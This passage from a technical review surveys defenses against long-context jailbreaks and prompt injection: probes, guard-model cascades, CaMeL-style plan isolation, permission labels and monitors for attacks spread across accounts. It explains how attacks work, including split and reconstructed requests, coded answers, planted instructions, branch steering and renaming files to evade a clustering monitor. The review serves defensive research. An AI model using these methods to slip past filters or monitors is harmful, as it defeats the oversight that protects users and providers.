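Now suppose the probe averages only over windows of ten neighboring tokens and takes the highest average. The window that covers the request scores +5 in both inputs, because text outside the window can't lower its score. Kramár and colleagues chose a probe of this kind, with attention weights inside each window. They tested it on harmful requests placed before, after or near the end of code that filled most of Gemini's million-token context window. The table compares this probe with other filters.

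| Filter | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 88% | 0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest ten-token window (chosen probe) | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 14% |
| Highest single tokens | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest single tokens, with 20 heads | 0% | 82% |
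| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a guard model | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The chosen probe was trained only on short inputs, but its changed formula let it do nearly as well as an attention probe trained on long ones. Training on long inputs cost 22 times as much, because the activations for so many million-token inputs don't fit in the training hardware's memory. The team also searched for better probes with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, and it also produced designs that use a maximum.

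Taking the maximum has the opposite weakness to averaging, because each added token is another chance for harmless text to score high by accident. The highest score therefore tends to rise with length. The team set each probe's threshold on short inputs, which probably explains why some probes flagged so many long ones. A probe with 20 heads adds up 20 separate maximums, each of which can drift upward. Averaging over ten tokens before taking the maximum removes most isolated spikes, which is why the chosen probe avoided the problem.

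The chosen probe could handle long inputs, but it still missed many attacks. In an automated red-teaming test, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote short harmful requests as parts of a story, and the probe missed 42% of the rewritten requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a guard model on the same text, missed 21%. The probe also missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the filter. Google has nevertheless deployed probes based on this work in Gemini to supplement other safeguards.

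A third kind of filter shows a similar decline with length. kNNGuard needs no training. It compares the model's activations at the last token with those from 100 stored examples, half of them harmful. In *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, Ronchetti (2026) measured how often it scored a harmful input above a harmless one. Guessing would give 50%. The figure fell from 74% on inputs of up to 256 tokens to 55% on those above 1,000. Adding longer stored examples raised it to 72%. Scoring the input at every 256th token and averaging the two highest scores raised it further, to 83%.

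Averaging the top two is a compromise between taking the maximum and averaging everything. But the harmful content in these test inputs usually ran from beginning to end, so the experiment is better evidence about comparing long inputs with short examples than about dilution.

### The price of many checks

Suppose a guard model reads 8,000 tokens at a time. A million-token input then takes 125 checks. If the model wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless chunks, and its errors are independent, the share of harmless inputs with at least one flag is

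1 − (1 − 0.001)^125 ≈ 12%

This is the formula for repeated attacks, now working against the defender. The table shows how the problem grows with length.

| Input (tokens) | Chunks | Harmless inputs flagged at 0.1% per chunk | Rate per chunk needed to keep the total at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 128,000 | 16 | 1.6% | 0.006% |
| 1,000,000 | 125 | 12% | 0.0008% |
| 10,000,000 | 1,250 | 71% | 0.00008% |

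To keep false alarms steady as inputs get longer, the defender has to make the filter more accurate in proportion to length, or raise its threshold and miss more attacks. Larger chunks require fewer checks, but an attack makes up a smaller share of each chunk. Overlapping chunks catch passages that a boundary would cut in two, but overlapping by half raises the number of checks from 125 to 249 and nearly doubles the amount of text the filter reads.

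Chunking without overlap adds little to the amount of text a filter must read. The chunks contain the same million tokens, and repeating 500 tokens of instructions with each chunk adds about 6%. The overhead in *LongGuard* was higher because its chunks were much shorter and its system also read the whole input first.

With 512-word chunks, the team measured a false alarm rate of 14% when the input fit in one chunk, 22% with eight chunks and 35% with 64. With 64-word chunks, the rate reached 75% at 32,000 words. The starting rates are high partly because some harmless samples came from benchmarks designed to look suspicious. The rates rose more slowly than they would have if errors on each chunk were independent, but guard models had already screened the filler, so ordinary documents might set off more false alarms.

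Errors on real documents probably cluster too. A pharmacology textbook may trigger a filter in dozens of chunks, while a novel triggers it in none. The filter would then flag fewer than 12% of all million-token inputs, but people in certain professions would see most of the false alarms.

### Harm that no chunk contains

A filter that checks each chunk separately can't detect harm that depends on several chunks together. For example, a chunk that holds one fragment of a split request, like those in Fu and colleagues' tests, may look harmless.

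The defender's work grows sharply when a filter has to check combinations of chunks. The 125 chunks of a million-token input form 7,750 pairs and 317,750 groups of three. Reading every pair means reading 124 million tokens, and at a false positive rate of 0.1% per pair, the filter would flag almost every harmless input.

Another of Ronchetti's tests shows the same limit in a harmless setting. The filter had to use both a passage and an answer to decide whether they agreed. Given a wrong answer and a correct one, it picked out the wrong one 99% of the time on short inputs but only 56% of the time on inputs above 1,000 tokens. Longer stored examples raised this only to 61%. Cutting the text into pieces and comparing their embeddings did no better than guessing.

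A filter can avoid checking every combination of input fragments by checking the model's reply instead. If the model puts the fragments together and acts on them, the harmful content usually appears together in the reply. The reply is also much shorter than a million-token input, and padding in the input doesn't dilute it.

### Anthropic's filters for inputs and answers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic safeguards that pair one filter that reads the user's input with another that reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it at any token. Both filters are language models fine-tuned on synthetic examples, which are generated using a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects called a constitution. The training data included automatically generated long-context attacks.

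The team tested an early version by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions on a forbidden subject. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it. None of them reported a method that got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. Many-shot jailbreaking was not among the successful techniques. The best reports used innocuous rewording and very long answers that earned points under the grading scheme.

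That version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product. A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. It cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5% in automated tests, but the red-teaming participants never attacked it. The strong red-teaming result therefore came from a different system than the one with low overhead. When the team applied the improved method to the original, broader set of weapons, the refusal rate was about 1.7%.

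*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further attacks exposed. In reconstruction attacks, the user scatters pieces of a forbidden question through harmless material, such as functions in a computer program, and asks the model to assemble it. The input filter misses the pieces. The user can also ask for the answer in code words or riddles, which the output filter can't interpret because it never sees the input that explains them.

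These attacks also make the model less useful to the attacker. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under another. The difference suggests that better attacks could preserve more of the model's ability.

Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, a single filter that reads the answer together with the input. It doesn't have to test combinations of fragments, because the model's reply shows which ones belong together. It still has to read the full input, so the compute it needs grows with input length, though software can store the results of that reading and reuse them as the answer grows. The exchange classifier took about 50% more compute to run than the separate filters.

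### Cheap filters first

A cascade reduces this cost by running a cheap filter on everything and a better one only on what the first finds suspicious. If the first filter costs c₁ per request, the second costs c₂, and a fraction f of requests goes on to the second, the average cost is

c₁ + f · c₂

In Anthropic's first cascade, the first filter used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic, so average compute was 43% of what the second filter would use alone. Cunningham and colleagues then replaced the first filter with an activation probe, which uses almost no compute, and sent 5.5% of traffic to the second filter. This reduced the average to about 5.5%, an eighth of the first cascade's.

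The table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
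| Two-stage cascade | 28 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe first | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large and well supported, though some of it comes from newer models and better software, which alone cut the second filter's compute to a third. The gain in security is less certain. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about four vulnerabilities, so finding only one may be partly luck. Participants spent about 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. Experts working outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks for the earlier cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools.

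Anthropic's probe resembles the one chosen for Gemini. In training, it averages scores over 16 neighboring tokens, and in use it keeps a moving average that can trigger a closer check at any point. Both probes respond to a short run of suspicious tokens and ignore isolated spikes. Probes and guard models tend to make different mistakes, so Anthropic's second stage combines their scores. In tests, this caught more attacks than either did alone.

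Google's cascade passes requests with low probe scores, blocks those with high scores, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kramár and colleagues got the fewest errors by sending about 8% of requests to Flash. A cascade that used Flash less often still made fewer errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error are wide.

Cascades suit long inputs because many false alarms lead to an extra check instead of a refusal. In the 125-chunk example, if a second filter wrongly confirms only 1% of the first one's false alarms, the share of harmless inputs refused falls from 12% to about 0.12%, with one extra check for every eight inputs. The reduction would be smaller in practice, because text that misleads one filter is more likely to mislead another.

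However, an attack that gets a low score from the probe never reaches the larger model, so improving the probe improves the whole cascade. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, found a way to do this with little extra computation. After the user's message, their software adds a short instruction to classify the input, reads the activations there, and removes the instruction before the model answers. Across three open models, this usually helped a probe recognize kinds of attack absent from its training, with average gains of up to four points on a 100-point scale. It worked about as well when the categories were labeled only "A" and "B".

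The instruction is only 29 tokens long, so it adds about the same amount of computation to any input. But David and Fomin, who work for the security company Zenity, did not test it on long inputs. Their main probe reads a single position at the end, much like kNNGuard, which had trouble with long inputs for that reason.

Anthropic's results leave a similar gap. When Cunningham and colleagues compared probes with guard models on recorded attacks, they cut every conversation to 20,000 tokens, about 2% of a million-token window. Their 0.05% refusal rate is an average over a month of ordinary traffic, in which most inputs were probably much shorter than a million tokens. It doesn't measure how often the system would refuse harmless inputs that fill the window.

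## Limiting what untrusted text can do

The more text a filter has to read, the more chances it has to miss an attack or flag something harmless. Designers of other defenses assume that hostile text will reach a model, and restrict what can happen afterwards instead of trying to recognize attacks. A rule that no web page may trigger a payment works the same way for one page as for a thousand, so its protection need not weaken as the input grows. But such rules also block harmless tasks, and they can block more of them as the input grows.

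### Why the database remedy doesn't carry over

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in December 2025 against expecting prompt injection to be fixed the same way as SQL injection, a database attack that programmers prevent by sending commands and data separately. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argued that detecting attacks, marking outside text and training models to favor real instructions all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data that language models don't make, because they only predict the next token.

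David C instead compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable". The advice that follows is to manage the remaining risk:

- Developers should use ordinary software to restrict what the system can do, as well as trying to keep malicious text out.
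- A model that processes someone's text should have only that person's privileges. An assistant reading mail from strangers should therefore have no tools that a stranger may not use.
- Marking outside text makes attacks harder, but blocking known phrases is unreliable because attackers can always reword them.
- Operators should log failed tool calls, which may be an attacker's early attempts.

If a system can't tolerate the risk that remains, it may be a poor use of a language model.

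### One request through CaMeL

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains it with the example of a user who asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes, which an attacker may have edited.

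1. A planning model reads the user's request but not the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that finds the notes, extracts the name and address, fetches the document and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the notes in a variable whose contents the planning model never sees.
3. A second model, the quarantined model, reads the notes and returns the name and the address. It has no tools, so a planted instruction to forward every file on the drive has no effect.
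4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with the people allowed to read it. The address came from the notes, so it inherits their tags.
5. Before sending the document, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. If the policy doesn't recognize the address as trusted, the interpreter asks the user.

The last two steps fix a flaw in an earlier design that Willison proposed in 2023. In that design, a planted line in the notes can't add a step to the program, but it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The program would then run as written and send the document to the wrong person.

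### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo tests agents on 97 simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, with attacks hidden in the material they read. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, divided the tools for these tasks among several cooperating agents. They then ran 949 attacked tasks per model, with and without CaMeL on each agent:

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
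|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so this test shows no benefit from adding it to that model. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger, adaptive attacks might still succeed. CaMeL's fixed plan is valuable mainly because its protection doesn't depend on which attacks the testers tried.

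*SecureClaw* (2026) reports that on the original, single-agent AgentDojo, none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks (30%). In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, undefended agents completed between 73% and 89% of those tasks on every model except Flash Lite. The two studies may have used different models and settings, so the gap between their results is not an exact measure of how much CaMeL reduces task completion.

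The loss appears smaller with better models. On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the same five models, but by 13.4 points on GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. The team switched off the policy checks for all these tests, so the figures reflect only the loss from fixing the plan in advance.

CaMeL also uses more computation. With GPT-4o, the median AgentDojo task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as with no defense, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL much slower than lighter defenses, partly because the planning model has to rewrite programs that fail. The planning model never reads the documents, so the computation used for rewriting shouldn't grow with their length. However, AgentDojo's inputs are short, and neither measurement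 tested whether it does.

### What the policies add

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with the policy checks off and on to separate the effect of the fixed plan from that of the policies. In about two-thirds of the task-attack pairs, the attack needed a tool call that would never appear in the plan, so fixing the plan was generally enough to stop it.

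Five of 622 completed attack runs succeeded with the checks off, and none of 588 succeeded with them on. But the checks also reduced the share of harmless tasks completed from 67% to 37.5% on GPT-5.2 and from 71% to 37.5% on another model. On this benchmark, they therefore prevented few attacks and blocked many harmless tasks. Without them, though, nothing stops an attacker from changing the recipient of a payment the user requested.

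Garby and colleagues also found leaks in CaMeL's tracking. The interpreter marks a variable as secret when a secret value causes the program to change it, but not when the secret causes the program to leave it unchanged. If such a variable determines whether the program sends an email, the program can reveal, for example, whether a bank balance is above some amount. The guarantee is therefore weaker than it looks, although an attacker can't easily get the planning model to write such a program, since that model never reads the attacker's text. The team built an alternative, Randori, on a programming language whose tracking they proved correct with a proof checker. With its checks on, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks on GPT-5.2, and 2 of 1,296 attack runs across three models succeeded.

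### Many sources, one label

Tags are also a way to deal with combinations of sources. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of an agent answering a user's mail. Alex has a message from Priya about unpublished sales figures and another from Marco, who may not see them. If the agent has read both, the software computes who may read its answer by taking the people common to both lists:

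{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The agent therefore can't send the answer to Marco without approval. For twenty sources, the software needs 19 such steps, even though the sources form more than a million possible groupings. It doesn't have to work out which groupings are dangerous, because the result inherits the restrictions of every source used.

The drawback is that each added source can shorten the list of permitted readers but never lengthen it. Suppose a recipient has a 90% chance of being allowed to read each document an agent uses, independent of the others. An answer based on 10 documents could go to that person without approval 35% of the time (0.9^10), and one based on 50 documents only 0.5% of the time. Documents in the same folder usually have the same readers, so the real decline should be slower. Still, longer inputs lead to more blocked actions and approval requests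 under this defense, whereas under a filter they lead to more missed attacks.

How fast this happens depends on how finely the software tracks its data. CaMeL tags each value separately, so a document restricts only the results that use it. An experimental version of the defense in GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent, keeps a single label for everything the agent has read, so one untrusted page can restrict the rest of the session.

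### Simpler designs

CaMeL is an elaborate case of a more general principle, that once an agent has read untrusted text, the text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six ways to apply it:

| Pattern | Restriction | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
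| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it comes from outside sources |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before reading anything untrusted | Change the content of a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Corrupt the answer for its own document |
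| Dual model | The planner handles extracted data by name, without reading it | Change the extracted data |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a complete program, as in CaMeL | Change the data the program handles |
| Context minimization | The software deletes text that has served its purpose | Influence whatever the model produced before the deletion |

They work through ten applications to show the drawbacks of each restriction. One is an assistant that sorts a user's files. If it has full access to the command line, reading a single hostile file could lead it to run harmful code. Asking the user to confirm each command is tedious, and attackers can make a harmful command look innocent. Limiting the assistant to a short list of fixed actions is safe but removes most of the model's ability to search by meaning.

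Even if the assistant commits in advance to using only search and move commands, a planted instruction could still make it find sensitive files and copy them to a public drive. The map-reduce pattern limits the damage further, because a hostile file can affect only how the assistant treats that file. It isolates files in the same way that answering from each retrieved passage separately isolates passages, and it is also weak at tasks that require comparing documents.

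Context minimization is the only one of the six aimed at the user's own message. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds text meant to get a large discount. The model first turns the message into a database query. The software then deletes the message, and the model writes its reply from the query results alone. The customer can still influence which offers the database returns, but the added text can no longer affect how the model presents them. Because the model loses the earlier text, this pattern suits short, self-contained requests better than conversations in which later questions depend on earlier details.

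Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simpler test that developers can apply to a whole agent. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of these three properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An assistant that reads all incoming mail, searches the user's inbox and sends replies has all three properties, so a spam message could make it forward private mail. The developer can let it read mail only from trusted senders, remove its access to private data, or require approval for messages to unknown recipients. If a task needs all three properties and can't continue in a new session with an empty context window, Meta recommends human approval or another reliable check.

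The rule applies in the same way however much the agent reads. But people often want a personal assistant because it combines all three properties, and Meta acknowledges that some popular uses, such as agents working in the background, will be hard to fit within the rule.

### Agents that call other agents or use a screen

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that it can fail when several agents work together. In their example, a user asks the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. One agent reads the applicant database, which contains a planted instruction. A coordinating agent then includes the summary in its request to a third agent, which sends messages. The third agent treats the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model reads the planted text and plans an extra email to the attacker.

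The team's remedy is to pass data between agents separately from instructions, in variables that the receiving planner can't read. This stopped the few attacks that had still succeeded in the AgentDojo tests, and lowered the success rate on the maintenance tasks by another 3.2 points on average. It works for agents in a hierarchy, where each takes requests from only one other. The team has not extended its guarantee to agents that all talk to one another, which would give ten agents 45 connections to protect instead of nine.

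Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because they normally look at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner writes a program in advance with branches for what might appear, such as a cookie notice or a failed click. The number of possible screens grows combinatorially, so the planner can't cover them all and relies on the common ones being predictable. The programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about 4 branches for AgentDojo tasks. On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, this design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

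An attacker can also exploit the prepared branches. If a program is written to close cookie notices, an advertisement can imitate one and get the agent to click through to a malicious site. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Every action comes from the original plan, but false information determines which branch the agent takes. CaMeL's policies help little here because "click" has no fixed meaning for a policy to check. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) reports that a later system, COBRA, completed 41.9% of 86 shared tasks, compared with 25.6% for the earlier design. COBRA therefore recovers some of the lost usefulness, though it still failed most of these tasks with up to five attempts at each.

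### When the task depends on what the agent reads

Setting a plan in advance works badly when the user can't specify the steps. Someone who asks an agent to complete the to-do list in an email wants the email to determine what the agent does. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With CaMeL's policies switched off, the planner wrote a loop that could carry out any instruction in the file, so whoever wrote the file could control the agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues traced most of CaMeL's failures on harmless tasks to plans that could not adapt to what the agent found.

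FIDES, a similar system from Microsoft, plans one step at a time and lets the planner look at untrusted text when it has to. After that, the agent needs human approval for consequential actions. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that the fair comparison is with agents that ask for approval before every consequential action, as some commercial coding agents do. They counted approvals on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini and also tested Prudentia, a version of FIDES that takes the policies into account when planning:

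| Agent | Approvals on completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48 | 24% |
| Labels and policies only | 32 | 36% |
| FIDES | 19 | 50% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59% |

By this measure, restrictions can make an agent more independent. Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a whole document, so a to-do list with ten items needs one approval instead of ten. But that approval also covers any item an attacker has added to the list.

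The study used harmless tasks and assumed that users approve what they should, so it does not measure how often people would catch an attack. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that frequent prompts lead users to approve without looking. Willison points out that anyone can make mistakes when tired, citing the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged. If longer inputs trigger more prompts, user approval may become a weaker protection, even though the software's rules remain just as strict.

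### Writing the policies

Someone also has to write and maintain the rules. To add a new tool server to Microsoft's experimental software, a developer must, for each tool, define the format of its results, write a function that assigns labels, and choose or write a policy. This work grows with the number of tools, not with the number of tokens or combinations of documents. But a forgotten label silently removes the protection. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), which announced the addition of FIDES to the company's Agent Framework in May, warns that the software treats data from any tool without a label as trusted and public.

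These are early deployments. Microsoft marks the feature as experimental, and developers have to switch it on. The version in GitHub's Copilot CLI covers only some tools on GitHub's own server. Microsoft has not published figures on how many people use either one or how often either stops attacks outside the laboratory.

### False documents and hostile users

None of these designs checks whether a document is true. If a retrieved page gives a false drug dose, the plan can run correctly, with the quarantined model extracting the dose faithfully and the interpreter passing it to the user. Meta lists misinformation among the problems its rule does not address. Both successful attacks on Randori relied on a false document. The user had asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker replaced the file with a different bill. Voting over separate passages can help when other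 sources give the right answer, but a bill usually has only one source.

The designs also treat the user's input as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues exclude jailbreaks and malicious tool descriptions from the attacks they try to stop. CaMeL's planning model reads the user's message directly, so if a user unknowingly copies hostile text from a website into a request, the model receives it as a trusted instruction. A user can also try to get a forbidden answer by filling the context window with invented exchanges, which doesn't require taking over a tool or changing a plan. Context minimization may remove some of these exchanges before the model replies, but only where the software can reduce the request to something as narrow as a database query.

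## Attack costs and defense costs compared

The claim that defense effort grows combinatorially with the input while attack effort stays flat fairly describes exhaustive testing, but it poorly describes the effort of running most defenses. Defenders do lose when harmless pieces add up to something harmful, but often because they lack information that more computing power can't supply.

### The argument at full strength

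An agent that reads 50 sources for one task has 1,225 pairs of sources in its context window and 2^50, or about 10^15, possible groupings. Any grouping might contain the pieces of an attack. A tester who tried a thousand groupings a second would need about 36,000 years to test them all.

The number of cases to test grows further if each of the 50 sources can be text, an image, a recording or a video. Each pair of sources then has 16 possible combinations of formats, which makes 19,600 pairs to test. For groups of any size, each source is either absent or present in one of four formats, so there are 5^50 possible groups, or about 10^35. These counts ignore the order of the sources, which can also affect whether an attack works.

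Testing a random sample of groupings can still miss many failures. If a tester tries 10,000 random groupings and none fails, the tester can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.03% of all groupings fail, however many there are. But with 10^15 groupings, nearly 300 billion could still fail. An attacker needs to find only one, and can then use it against every system built on the same model.

Testers have fewer combinations to try if attacks use few pieces. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes software that splits harmful agent tasks into three to nine harmless-looking subtasks, with an average of six. Fifty sources form about 16 million groups of six, which the same tester could try in under five hours. But doubling the sources to 100 produces about 1.2 billion groups, 75 times as many, so the work still grows much faster than the input.

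### Testing a defense and running it

This argument conflates the work of exhaustively testing a system with the work of running a defense. Exhaustive testing requires searching the possible combinations, while a defense only has to process the input that arrived, and its designer can choose a method whose computation grows slowly. For 50 sources, permission tracking takes 49 steps and RobustRAG's vote takes 50 model calls.

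Some designs also reduce the need for testing. RobustRAG's guarantee holds whatever the poisoned passages say, so there is no need to test different wordings. No comparable proof exists for a model trained to ignore planted instructions, so its developer has to rely on testing a tiny share of the possible inputs.

The effort an attack takes isn't always fixed either. With voting, an attacker has to plant more passages as the system retrieves more. An attack on a closed model can take many thousands of queries to develop, though the attacker can often reuse it against many victims.

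The table compares the cases. "Measured" means an experiment tested the entry at one or more input sizes, and "derived" means it follows from a formula or the design of the defense.

| Attack and defense | What the attacker pays as the input grows | What the defender pays | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many-shot prompts, safety training | More examples for more success (measured to about 70,000 tokens) | Slow growth with no upper limit (derived from a measured power law) | Prompts longer than those used in training |
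| Many-shot prompts, text added after the question | More examples, with little gain (measured to 256 shots) | Near-constant computation (measured to 256 shots) | Attacks written to counteract the added text |
| Split requests in padding, more reasoning | Cheap filler text (derived) | More reasoning for the same safety (measured to 64,000 tokens) | Requests the model pieces together and answers |
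| Poisoned documents, voting | A majority of the retrieved passages, so linear growth (derived) | One model call per passage, so linear growth (derived, with delay measured at ten passages) | Answers that depend on several passages |
| Hidden instructions, trained resistance | One text, prepared among 10 sources and used among 100 (measured) | A success rate per source that must fall as sources are added (derived) | Attacks that still succeed |
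| Requests in images, transcription and a text filter | Little gain from extra images alone (measured) | One transcription per image, so linear growth (derived) | Pictures that are harmful only together |
| Harmful text in long inputs, chunked filter | More padding, with less effect than before (measured to 32,000 words) | Linear computation (measured to 32,000 words) and more false alarms (measured) | Harm that no single chunk contains |
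| Hostile text read by agents, permission limits | No new permissions from a longer input (derived) | Near-constant protection, but more blocked actions as sources accumulate (both derived) | False information and jailbreaks by the user |

None of the defense costs in the table grows combinatorially, but most were measured on inputs far shorter than a million tokens, so the linear and near-constant entries are partly extrapolations. Google's tests of probes on Gemini are an exception, because their inputs filled most of a million-token window.

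### When only the combination is harmful

Three rows of the table leave the same gap, harm that exists only when pieces are combined. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, describe how a user can exploit this with what they call mosaic prompts. The user asks for permissible parts in separate conversations and assembles them afterwards. In their notation, the harmful result is

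w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

where each e is a permissible piece and S is the structure that joins them. For example, one function that encrypts files and another that deletes them both have ordinary uses, but they can also be parts of ransomware. A better filter doesn't help if each piece really is permissible.

In the most extreme case, a model is allowed to give only two answers. If the model can follow instructions for encoding text, a user could use one answer for 0 and the other for 1 to extract a forbidden text one bit at a time. Glukhov and colleagues also prove that a filter that reads only the output can't reliably recognize forbidden text in a code only the user knows.

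They acknowledge several limits. The user has to know the structure S, and pieces as small as single letters are useless to someone who doesn't already know the answer. The models of 2023 couldn't reliably follow encoding instructions. The proof about coded text does not strictly apply to a filter that reads the input and output together, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does.

Glukhov and colleagues describe one case where the combinatorial claim is almost literally true. A provider could limit a model to approved inputs and outputs, then check every combination of a certain size. They warn that checking so many combinations could take unreasonable resources. They instead recommend access controls, which restrict what untrusted text and users can affect, much as permission limits do.

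A mosaic attack doesn't need a long context window, since the pieces can go into short, separate conversations. When all the pieces are in one window, the defender can see them together and check the model's answer. Connecting pieces that arrive through different accounts is harder.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built such an attack and a defense against it in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. A weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, divided difficult cybersecurity exercises among GPT-5.2 agents, each of which saw only an ordinary-looking task. Together they solved 37% to 40% of the exercises, while the weaker model alone solved none. A standard monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught this attack only a fifth as often as it caught earlier agent attacks.

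The defense groups similar requests into clusters and compares each new request with the clusters instead of every past conversation. Regrouping all N past conversations for each new request would take work proportional to N². With M clusters, the work is roughly proportional to M, plus a sorting step that grows slightly faster than M. A language model examines a cluster only when enough suspicious material has accumulated in it, so about 99% of traffic has almost no added delay.

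The new monitor caught more attacks, but its success fell as harmless traffic grew:

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Attacks caught, standard monitor | Attacks caught, new monitor | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75% | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | 55% | 66% | About 1.5% |

Real services probably have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. In two months of testing, attackers also found that they could spread an attack over several clusters by renaming files or changing vocabulary. Brown and colleagues changed the monitor in response but do not claim to have solved the problem.

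In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examine what happens when a provider can't tell that several accounts belong to one attacker. Their theoretical defender has unlimited computing power, a complete history of requests and exact knowledge of what each request provides. They prove that even this defender can't reliably stop attacks while rarely blocking legitimate requests if attackers can open new accounts and retry. The same record of requests could come from one attacker who pools the answers or from several unrelated people who don't.

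They also tested ten practical policies on 91 harmful programming tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same functionality. No policy stopped the attacks while keeping blocks to at most 1% of those harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. On types of tasks new to the defenses, attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time on the first attempt and always by the second.

Defenders can therefore fail here, as the combinatorial argument concludes, but for a different reason. Sun and colleagues' ideal defender could check every combination without using any resources and would still not know who was going to combine the answers. They suggest better identity checks, charging for new accounts and controlling how answers are used. None of these requires checking combinations, though stricter identity checks reduce privacy and access.

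### Does adversarial training keep up?

Developers can also train models to resist attacks, and both attackers and developers can use more computing power as models grow. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) compared how much each side gains from doing so. They turned open models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters into classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam. In each round of adversarial training, they attacked 200 examples and then trained the model on a mixture of attacked and clean ones.

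For spam, they measured how much computing power an attacker needed for a 2% success rate as the defender spent more on training. On logarithmic axes, the relation was roughly a straight line:

attack compute ∝ (training compute)^s

The slope s was below 1 at every model size studied, so doubling the training compute forced the attacker to use less than twice as much compute. If the slope were 0.5, for example, a defender who used 100 times as much compute would increase the compute an attacker needed only tenfold. However, the whole line shifted in the defender's favor as models got larger. If that trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would take more compute than defending it.

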